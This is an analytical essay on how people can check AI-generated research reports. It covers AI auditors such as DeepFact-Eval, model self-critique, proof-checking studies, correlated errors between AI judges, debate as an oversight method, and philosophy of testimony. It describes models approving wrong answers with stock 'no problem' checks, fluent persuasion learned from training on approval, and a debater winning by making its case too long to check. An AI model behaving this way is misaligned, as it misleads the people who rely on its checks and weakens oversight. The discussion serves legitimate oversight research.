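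Most deep research reports contain nothing a reader can run to check them. The town could test the advice about its reservoir only by building the reservoir and waiting for a drought.

### A model disputes, a specialist rules

For reports like that, the main alternative to a human reader is another AI model. In the *DeepFact* study, the specialists judged the hidden test claims much more accurately once a model had challenged their verdicts. Huang and colleagues call the procedure Audit-then-Score. It works like this:

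1. Specialists label each claim as supported or not, and these labels become the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares the two cases and changes the label if the model's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the model against the revised labels, then repeat the process with a better model.

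The specialists did not know how good each model was.

| Round | Model that challenged the labels | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing specialists' work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

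Correct verdicts on the 143 hidden claims rose from 87 to 130, while the three extra rounds took about half as much time as the first. In round 1 the model alone was right on 104 of the claims (73%), so the specialist and the model together did better than either alone. The model was right on 40 claims that the specialist had gotten wrong, and the specialist accepted the correction on 32 of them.

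It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the models. The specialists rechecked the same claims in every round, and Huang and colleagues say that this encouraged them to reconsider carefully. A person who rereads her own verdict may notice a mistake without any help, and by the third round she also knows the report and the literature better. To separate these effects from the models' contribution, the researchers would have needed another group of specialists who rechecked the claims without seeing a model's evidence, but they describe no such group. Comparing one round with the next doesn't separate them either, because the challengers got stronger as the specialists gained practice.

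If rereading alone had corrected a quarter of the 56 original mistakes and spoiled none of the right answers, accuracy would have reached 71%, and the models would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points of improvement. The quarter is a guess, and it might be too high, because specialists corrected none of the 16 mistakes they shared with the model in round 1. However, the model's agreement may have discouraged them from checking again.

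A version of the experiment without people, in which one model audited another, gives better evidence that the models contributed. When one version of DeepFact-Eval audited the other, the result scored higher than either version had alone, whichever did the auditing. Practice between rounds doesn't explain this gain, as it might with specialists. It also made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker model did the auditing, which suggests that the result depended mainly on the evidence the two models had found between them.

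### What an AI check costs

DeepFact-Eval, the challenger in the last two rounds, checks a claim by first reading the whole report to understand the claim in context. It then writes up to five search queries and has a cheaper model summarise the documents it finds. Summaries often leave out the deciding detail, so it goes back to each document with specific questions. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it runs one more round of searches. It then gives a verdict with reasons.

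It can also save money by checking related claims in groups that share searches. The table shows what Huang and colleagues measured with GPT-4.1. The last column is calculated from their figures and is a range because those figures imply slightly different shares of supported claims in the benchmark.

| Claims checked together | Cost per claim | Cost for 300 claims | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught |
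|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | $348 | 83.4% | 75–79% |
| 5 | $0.30 | $90 | 77.9% | 61–65% |
| 10 | $0.21 | $63 | 76.3% | 56–60% |

Nearly all the accuracy lost through grouping comes from errors that the grouped versions miss, since all three versions approve about 88% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues describe the loss as minor, but catching little more than half of the errors instead of three-quarters is a large drop for someone who wants to find them.

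Even the full version costs far less than a specialist, who would charge over $2,500 to check 300 such claims. The two also work well together. If DeepFact-Eval performed as it did on the benchmark, it would flag four or five of the six errors in the 300-claim report, along with about 35 sound claims. A specialist could rule on those 40 or so claims in under seven hours. If she accepted 80% of the correct challenges, as the specialists did in round 1, just over two errors would remain, compared with 2.4 when she spent 50 hours checking every claim herself.

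That comparison is optimistic about DeepFact-Eval in at least one respect, because Huang and colleagues score it against labels that specialists had revised after reading its arguments. If those arguments led a specialist to accept something false, the benchmark now counts DeepFact-Eval's mistake as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the models used to challenge its labels, and they plan a new expert audit whenever more than 5% of the labels have changed.

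The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on three older collections of claims. On SciFact, one of these, it agreed with 84.6% of the existing labels. The researchers then re-examined the disagreements, found that some of the labels were doubtful, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. But this method could only raise the score, because they didn't recheck the claims where DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed and would have missed any that both got wrong. The evidence from another collection, ExpertQA, is more convincing. Experts who couldn't see either verdict sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of 30 disputed claims.

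### Wrong answers that pass, sound proofs that fail

Other AI checkers have done much worse. The simplest approach is to ask a model to check its own work as it goes. *ReFlect* (Huang, May 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. (This is a different Huang from the one behind *DeepFact*.) After every three steps of a problem, the model had to go through a checklist that covered its assumptions, its consistency and whether it was heading in the right direction.

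The checks were nearly useless. Huang audited 100 of them, and 90 were stock phrases reporting no problem. The checks changed the answer in one of 60 runs with Qwen and in none of the 60 with Llama. In wider tests of methods that rely on a model's own critique, the models accepted wrong answers at least 76% of the time. Huang attributes this more to the arrangement than to the models, because the same stream of text has to contain both the reasoning and the checking. He got better results by moving control to ordinary code outside the model, which sends each problem to a suitable tool and rejects badly formed output.

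A checker can also reject nearly everything. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 300 short proofs in a simple logical language, half of them correct. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300, so it must have rejected at least 141 of the 150 correct ones. Llama-3.1-405B, by contrast, accepted 84% of all the proofs.

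Seven of the strongest models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did far better, judging 94% to 97% of the proofs correctly. When they also had to identify the first error, they scored 89% to 94%. Weaker models' scores dropped much more. GPT-4o's fell from 51%, about what random guessing would achieve, to 23%. GPT-4.1 reported an error in one correct proof, but its description of the error went back and forth before concluding that there wasn't one.

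Those proofs had a median length of 29 lines. Arkoudas and Batzoglou then gave four strong models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with many nested assumptions. They had planted one error in each of nine proofs and left the other 41 correct.

| Model | Short proofs judged correctly | Long proofs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 52% |
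| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 48% |

Calling every long proof correct without reading it would have scored 82%, but it would have found none of the errors. The models' lower scores show that they rejected many sound proofs. A simple program can check proofs in this language perfectly, so nobody needs a model to do it. But no such program exists for arguments in ordinary English, and models that lose track of 800 formal lines may well lose track of a long report too, though newer models may do better.

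GPT-5 was inconsistent even on the short proofs. It flagged a badly written assumption in one proof but did not flag an assumption with the same fault in another. A specialist who sees GPT-5 catch one kind of mistake therefore can't rely on it to catch that kind every time.

### Right for the wrong reason

A checker's verdict can be right even when its reasons are wrong. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) examines models that look for security flaws in code. One of its examples contains a use-after-free error, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then tries to read from it. The model correctly reported this error but put it on the wrong line. It had relied on an outdated comment and concluded that a certain function released the memory, so it placed the fault on the next line, when the real fault was a few lines further down. Repairing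 the line the model named would have left the error in the program.

To find such cases automatically, Hu and colleagues required six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, to fill in a structured record listing each piece of memory, what the program did to it and in what order. A checking system called VERA, made mostly of ordinary code, then compared the record with the program and looked for contradictions.

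A correct verdict was no sign that the reasoning behind it was sound, because mistakes in the records were about as common with correct verdicts as with incorrect ones. VERA found that the verdict conflicted with the rest of the record in 64% of cases with correct verdicts and 59% of cases with incorrect ones. Errors about how the state of the memory changed occurred in 39% of cases in both groups.

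A plain AI judge that read the models' ordinary written explanations found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where VERA found an error. Some of these may not be the judge's mistakes, because VERA may sometimes be wrong and the written explanations may not have contained every error in the structured records.

A test with planted errors avoids both difficulties. Hu and colleagues altered correct records in 13 ways and gave the same altered records to VERA and to AI judges. VERA caught every error in the order of state changes but missed between a third and a half of the errors in the lists of variables and operations. GPT-4.1 caught at most half of the ordering errors, depending on the type of security flaw. Mistral's model caught all of them, but on some other checks it raised false alarms on up to 26% of the records.

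### When the writer and the checker share an error

In the use-after-free example, the AI judge read the same outdated comment as the first model and made the same mistake. Its agreement gave no extra evidence that the first model was right, because anything that misled one model was likely to mislead the other.

A second opinion can be much less useful if the checker approves most wrong claims. Suppose that 10% of a report's claims are wrong and that a checker approves 95% of the sound ones. If it also approves 20% of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved claim is wrong falls from 10% to 2.3%. If it approves 76% of the wrong ones, the rate Huang reports for wrong answers, the chance falls only to 8.2%. A reader who sees only that the claims were approved can't tell which kind of checker approved them.

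Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues had six models examine 1,468 pieces of code, and all six wrongly reported a flaw in the same 103 safe ones, so a majority vote would have been wrong on all 103. The count alone doesn't prove that the errors had a common cause. If about half of the code was safe, six models that each flagged 72% of it at random would also produce about 100 unanimous false alarms. The study's pairs of functions, each made up of a flawed version and its repaired version, provide better evidence. In 32.3% of the pairs, a model's record had exactly the same errors for both versions. The models seem to have been reacting to the look of the code, which is much the same before and after a repair.

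There is little evidence that a model should never check its own work. Arkoudas and Batzoglou included proofs written by some of the models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own faulty proofs no more often than o3's. The acceptance rate for o3 was 33 percentage points higher on its own faulty proofs than on Gemini's, but there were too few proofs to rule out chance. Models from different companies have often learned from much the same text, and they search the same web, so changing the model won't help if an influential source is wrong.

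A different kind of checker is more likely to make different mistakes. When VERA's code only has to confirm that a variable exists, a comment about what a function does can't mislead it. A specialist who phones the water company gets information that no search would have found. But simply adding another approval can reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues required an AI auditor to agree with the specialist before any label changed, accuracy in the last round fell slightly, from 90.9% to 90.2%, because the rule blocked some good corrections.

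### Debate between models

Audit-then-Score relies on the idea that confirming a flaw somebody has pointed out takes far less effort than establishing that there are none. In the reservoir report, a critic could point to the two population figures, and the reader could confirm the conflict in a minute. Some researchers hope the same idea will work for much harder questions.

In a debate, one model defends an answer and another attacks it, while a person who may know less than either model judges. The critic has to say where the argument goes wrong, and the judge rules on that point alone, without reading the whole argument. Suppose the defender has a chain of 300 steps, each building on the last. The critic first says whether the result at step 150 is already false. If it is, the flaw is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. By halving the range each time, the critic can narrow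 the dispute to a single step in at most nine rounds, and the judge only needs to be competent to assess that step.

The *DeepFact* results offer some support for relying on human judges, since the specialists usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones. But they were judging claims in their own fields, and both sides could cite published evidence. A judge who knew less might have accepted more bad objections from a fluent critic.

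Debate has a deeper difficulty with long arguments. The critic can narrow down the dispute only if it can tell which half contains the flaw, but it may have good reason to think the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the false step. This could happen if every step looks about equally plausible and finding the false one would take more work than either model can do. The critic then has nothing specific to show the judge, and if it picks a step at random, it will be wrong 299 times out of 300.

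The judge can't get around this by inspecting a few steps herself. Suppose each of the 300 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right. She would be justified in accepting any step she inspects, but the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

She then needs a rule for arguments in which nobody can find a flaw. If she accepts them, a model can win by making its case too long and intricate for the critic to follow. If she rejects them, an honest model loses whenever the truth needs a long argument.

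## What can one justifiably believe about an answer nobody has fully checked?

The judge in a debate can also believe a long argument to some degree without fully accepting it. She then has to work out how much confidence the evidence supports. Hume considered this problem for long calculations in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

Hume writes that people make mistakes when they apply the rules of arithmetic, even though the rules themselves never fail. Someone who has finished a calculation should therefore judge how likely it is to be right by considering how often her earlier calculations were right and how intricate this one is. If a bookkeeper got 95 of her last 100 sums of a certain length right, and knows nothing else about a new sum of that length, she should be about 95% confident in it.

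Hume argues that even adding two numbers falls slightly short of certainty. His reason is that a long sum is not certain, though it would be if each addition in it were. A doubt too small to notice in one step can become large over many, as it did in the judge's 300-step argument.

He adds that merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill. He probably means double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places so that the totals have to agree. The totals will disagree if one entry is wrong, but they will still agree if a transaction is missing from both places.

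### Doubts about the check

Hume then applies the same doubt to the bookkeeper's estimate of her own reliability. That estimate is also a judgment, and she may have gotten it wrong, so she should lower her confidence. But this correction is a judgment too, and needs its own correction. Hume concludes that an endless series of reductions must leave her with no confidence at all.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because endless reductions can have a small total effect if they shrink quickly enough. If the first doubt removes 5% of the bookkeeper's confidence, the next removes 0.5% of what is left, and each later reduction is a tenth of the one before, her confidence never falls below 94%. Doubt about an estimate also doesn't always justify lowering it. If she thinks her true success rate is equally likely to be 93% or 97%, she should still be 95% confident in her next sum.

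*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called Hume's argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Hume himself said nobody had ever sincerely held its conclusion. He thought people keep believing things because the mind strains to follow the later corrections, so they have little effect on it. This explains why people keep their beliefs, but it doesn't establish whether they are justified in doing so.

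Hume's regress argument fails, but a reader can still accept his starting point, that confidence in a long calculation depends on the calculator's record, without accepting that this confidence must shrink to nothing. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, considers the regress only a corollary of a more interesting argument about deduction at the start of Hume's section.

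The reply also assumes that later doubts are smaller than the first, which is reasonable for a bookkeeper who knows her own record well. It is less reasonable for someone who trusts a report because an AI model approved it but doesn't know how many wrong claims that model approves, since she may have more reason to doubt the model's check than the report.

### Trusting people who have the evidence

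Hume describes a mathematician who grows more confident in his proof each time he rereads it, more confident still when his friends approve, and most confident when scholars everywhere do. But in much modern research, no single colleague could check everything.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then analysed it, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on a third of the material. They measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

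Hardwig argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that someone else does. If we want to say that anybody knows the result of the physics experiment, he thinks we must accept either that a person can know something without having the evidence, or that the knowledge belongs to the group and to no individual in it. He leaves the choice to his readers, though he suspects they will find the second option easier to accept. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, takes up the cases from this paper and from Hardwig's 1991 paper on the same subject, and proposes a way for a person to gain knowledge through trust.

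Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody had made each measurement, though nobody had made them all. But a deep research report can contain a claim whose evidence no person has examined, and the chain then ends with the model. Philosophers may disagree about whether a model can "have" evidence, but either way the reader can't assume that a person has checked the evidence.

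Hardwig's argument also requires a reason to trust the person being relied on. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust*, trusting a scientist means trusting that she is knowledgeable and truthful. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a trustworthy person must be competent and committed to doing what others trust her to do. Some of these grounds apply to a model more than others.

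Of the reasons to trust an expert, competence carries over best to models, because researchers can give a model thousands of test questions, far more than any physicist would agree to answer. The results may not apply to a different task, but the same is true of people, as with Kahneman and Klein's auditor.

Honesty is harder to assess. Hardwig lists reasons for a layperson to distrust an expert, such as a personal interest in the outcome or a refusal to admit a mistake that would damage the expert's standing. A model has no career to protect, but training on people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, so a reader has the same reason to discount its fluency as she has to discount a salesman's.

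Accountability carries over least from human experts to models. A physicist who invents data can lose her job, and her co-authors have reason to watch for it because their names are on the paper. A model loses nothing when an answer is wrong. Its developer may lose customers, which gives the company a reason to improve its answers on average, but much less reason to worry about any particular one. A specialist who signs a report written by a model risks her own reputation, but her signature is good evidence only if she has checked the report.

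### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check each one. Nobody could check the proof by hand, even with a large team. Appel and Haken later wrote that mathematicians who had not followed the earlier work were rather dismayed, because the computations made the proof longer than their profession had traditionally accepted.

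*Revisiting 'The New 4CT Problem'* describes the traditional view that proofs are certain, convincing, surveyable (one person can read and check the whole) and knowable a priori (by reasoning alone). Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof has a gap, and that mathematicians filled it by experiment when they ran a computer. He accepted that they knew the theorem was true, but thought this knowledge was partly empirical, like a chemist's.

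Mathematicians had long relied on work they had not checked, which is a difficulty for Tymoczko. If relying on a computer makes a proof empirical, relying on other people's hand checks presumably does too. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that the four-colour proof also required people to examine about ten thousand arrangements of countries by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this, and nobody seemed bothered about possible errors in the hand checks.

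Tyler Burge gave a deeper reply in 1998. He argued that a mathematician who uses a lemma she proved yesterday is entitled to rely on her memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason to doubt it. He also argued that Appel and Haken could rely in the same way on a computer doing their reasoning for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that a person can have this entitlement without understanding what it rests on, but the ability that produces the belief has to be reliable.

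Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge gained from a computer-assisted proof is a priori. McEvoy (2008), in *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*, finds no good argument against calling it a priori, while *computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that his defence fails. Burge once claimed that a person could learn something purely a priori from another person's words, but he came to regard this as a large mistake, because she first has to see or hear the words. The same seems to apply to reading a computer's output.

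Both sides of this dispute accept that a computer can give people good reason to believe a theorem. For someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer, Burge's comparison with memory matters more than the label "a priori". Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case their program was testing and how. Nobody can describe a language model's computation in that way, so the comparison gives little support for believing a result that a model states without a proof.

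The comparison works much better for a proof assistant, because its kernel applies rules that people wrote and understand. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) similarly argued that the remedy for the unreadable proof of the four-colour theorem was to use the computer more, aiming for one run of a program that somebody had proved correct. A person can therefore be justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis because Lean and the other checkers accepted the proof, provided that the formal statement faithfully expresses the hypothesis. To believe the results in OpenAI's roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof, that person needs evidence about the model that wrote them.

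### Judging an expert without being one

A specialist who can't check an answer is in much the same position as a novice listening to experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe, and identified five sources of evidence. The last column of this table applies them to a model's answer that no expert can check.

| Source of evidence | How it helps a novice | What is left if experts can't check the answer |
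|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | She can see who deals better with objections | Little, because a model can respond fluently to any objection |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people may have reached the same conclusion separately | Agreement from other models, which may share the error |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | She learns whom the field considers competent | Opinions about the model, but not about this answer |
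| Interests and biases | She can discount self-serving claims | Most of it, since she can ask who trained the model and what they rewarded |
| Track record | She learns how often each expert has been right | The record on questions that somebody could check |

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends similar questions to policymakers. It suggests that people without technical expertise have to rely on everyday social judgment to decide whom to believe. That judgment comes from dealing with people, and it may be less useful with a model that sounds equally sure of everything.

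Goldman warned against simply counting experts. If a hundred people repeat what one person told them, a novice who has already counted that person learns nothing from the rest. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement can be evidence even when it isn't independent. For example, a number theorist who accepts a colleague's theorem after skimming the proof adds some support, because she would probably have objected if the theorem contradicted something she knew. Similarly, a second model's agreement supports an answer only if there was a reasonable chance that the model would have disagreed had the answer been wrong.

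*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice who tries to settle such disagreements will reliably reach a better justified judgment. But Goldman's case for track records is hard to dismiss entirely. A layperson can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day an astronomer predicted. After several correct predictions, she has good reason to believe the next one.

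### From answers people can check to answers they can't

With an astronomer, the layperson is using past eclipses to judge a prediction of another eclipse. To trust a model on questions that nobody can check, a reader has to extend its record to questions that may differ from the ones it was tested on. This is sound if:

- the record includes all the model's answers, and not only those that somebody chose to publish
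- the people who judged those answers judged them correctly
- neither the model nor the way people use it has changed since
- the unchecked questions are similar in kind and difficulty to the checked ones, or the reader can correct for the difference

The last condition is the most likely to fail, because people often leave a question unchecked because it is difficult. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and gets 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Experts check 90% of the easy answers but only 10% of the hard ones, and they make no mistakes.

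| Questions | Checked answers | Errors among them | Unchecked answers | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 720 | 18 | 80 | 2 |
| Hard | 20 | 8 | 180 | 72 |
| All | 740 | 26 (3.5%) | 260 | 74 (28.5%) |

The model was right on 96.5% of the answers that experts checked. A reader who assumes the same rate for an unchecked answer will be 96.5% confident in it, but only 71.5% of the unchecked answers are correct. The rates differ because the checked answers were mostly to easy questions, even though the experts made no mistakes and all their verdicts were recorded.

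She can do better by keeping a separate record for each level of difficulty. The experts found 8 errors in 20 hard answers, so she should expect about 72 in the 180 hard answers they did not check. But 20 is a small sample, so the true error rate for hard questions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. She also has to assume that the 20 were typical. If the experts chose the hard questions that were easiest to check, the others may be harder.

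A model's good record on short answers can be a very poor guide to its reliability on long ones. The strong models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested did well on short proofs but not on long ones. Developers also train reasoning models mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so a record on such tasks may show the models at their best.

When a check is possible but expensive, the reader can have a random sample of the unchecked answers checked. If she had 30 of the 260 checked thoroughly, she would find eight or nine errors on average, and would no longer believe that the error rate was 3.5%. Replacing a difficult case with an easier one would give the sample the same fault as the original record.

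When answers are too hard for anyone to check, experts can't measure a model's accuracy by checking a sample. They can instead test it on hard questions whose answers they know but the model has not seen, as the organisers of First Proof did. They can also record its answers to open questions. If other people later settle 50 of those questions, the model's score on the 50 is better evidence than its score on textbook problems, though the questions people settle first are probably easier than the ones that remain.

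### Human work that nobody fully checked

A defender of AI answers could object that human knowledge never met these conditions either. Referees miss most planted errors, and Hardwig writes that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems suspicious. Yet much of what scientists publish holds up well enough for others to use. Later use seems to catch errors that checking before publication misses, because a wrong formula makes a machine fail or a false lemma leads to a contradiction. An error in a result nobody uses may survive for a century without doing much harm.

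Sometimes scientists don't need to find the error. William Bugg, one of 99 coauthors on the physics paper, was confident in the team's measurement, but he expected another group to produce considerably better results within three years and the paper to no longer be of general interest within five.

The four-colour problem gives the objection some support. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Part of Kempe's argument was still sound, including his treatment of countries with four neighbours, according to notes from East Tennessee State University. Heawood used Kempe's ideas to prove that five colours are enough.

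But that recovery depended on Heawood finding the flaw before too many other results relied on the proof. Suppose an error has a constant chance of surfacing, at a rate of *λ* per year, and that each affected piece of work leads to *g* more per year. When the error surfaces, the average number of affected works, counting the original, is:

*λ* / (*λ* − *g*), if *g* is smaller than *λ*

If people take five years on average to discover an error, *λ* is 0.2. The average number of affected works is then two when *g* is 0.1, four when *g* is 0.15, and 20 when *g* is 0.19. Once *g* reaches 0.2, the average grows without limit, because new work builds on the error at least as fast as people discover it. Real growth would stop eventually, but by then people might have a lot of work to correct.

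The defender can reply that *λ* should rise too, because every new use is another chance to notice the error. If each use has a 5% chance of exposing the error, people will find it after 20 uses on average, whether those uses take ten years or one afternoon, so faster work would do no extra damage.

This reply is right as long as each use tests the answer as well as before. An engineer who builds something with a wrong formula may see it fail, but a model that copies the formula into another report has not tested it. A model with the same misconception won't detect the error either. If the chance that a use exposes the error falls from 5% to 0.5%, the average number of uses before anyone notices it rises from 20 to 200.

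The available evidence doesn't show whether that chance is falling. The sign error in OpenAI's October manuscripts was found within a day, while Kempe's flaw took 11 years to find, but few mathematical papers attract so much attention. The human record is also hard to judge because historians can count only the errors that somebody eventually found.

Some errors take a long time to surface, however many people use the result. If a town used the wrong population figure to size its reservoir, thousands of residents could drink from it every day and not discover the error until the first long drought.
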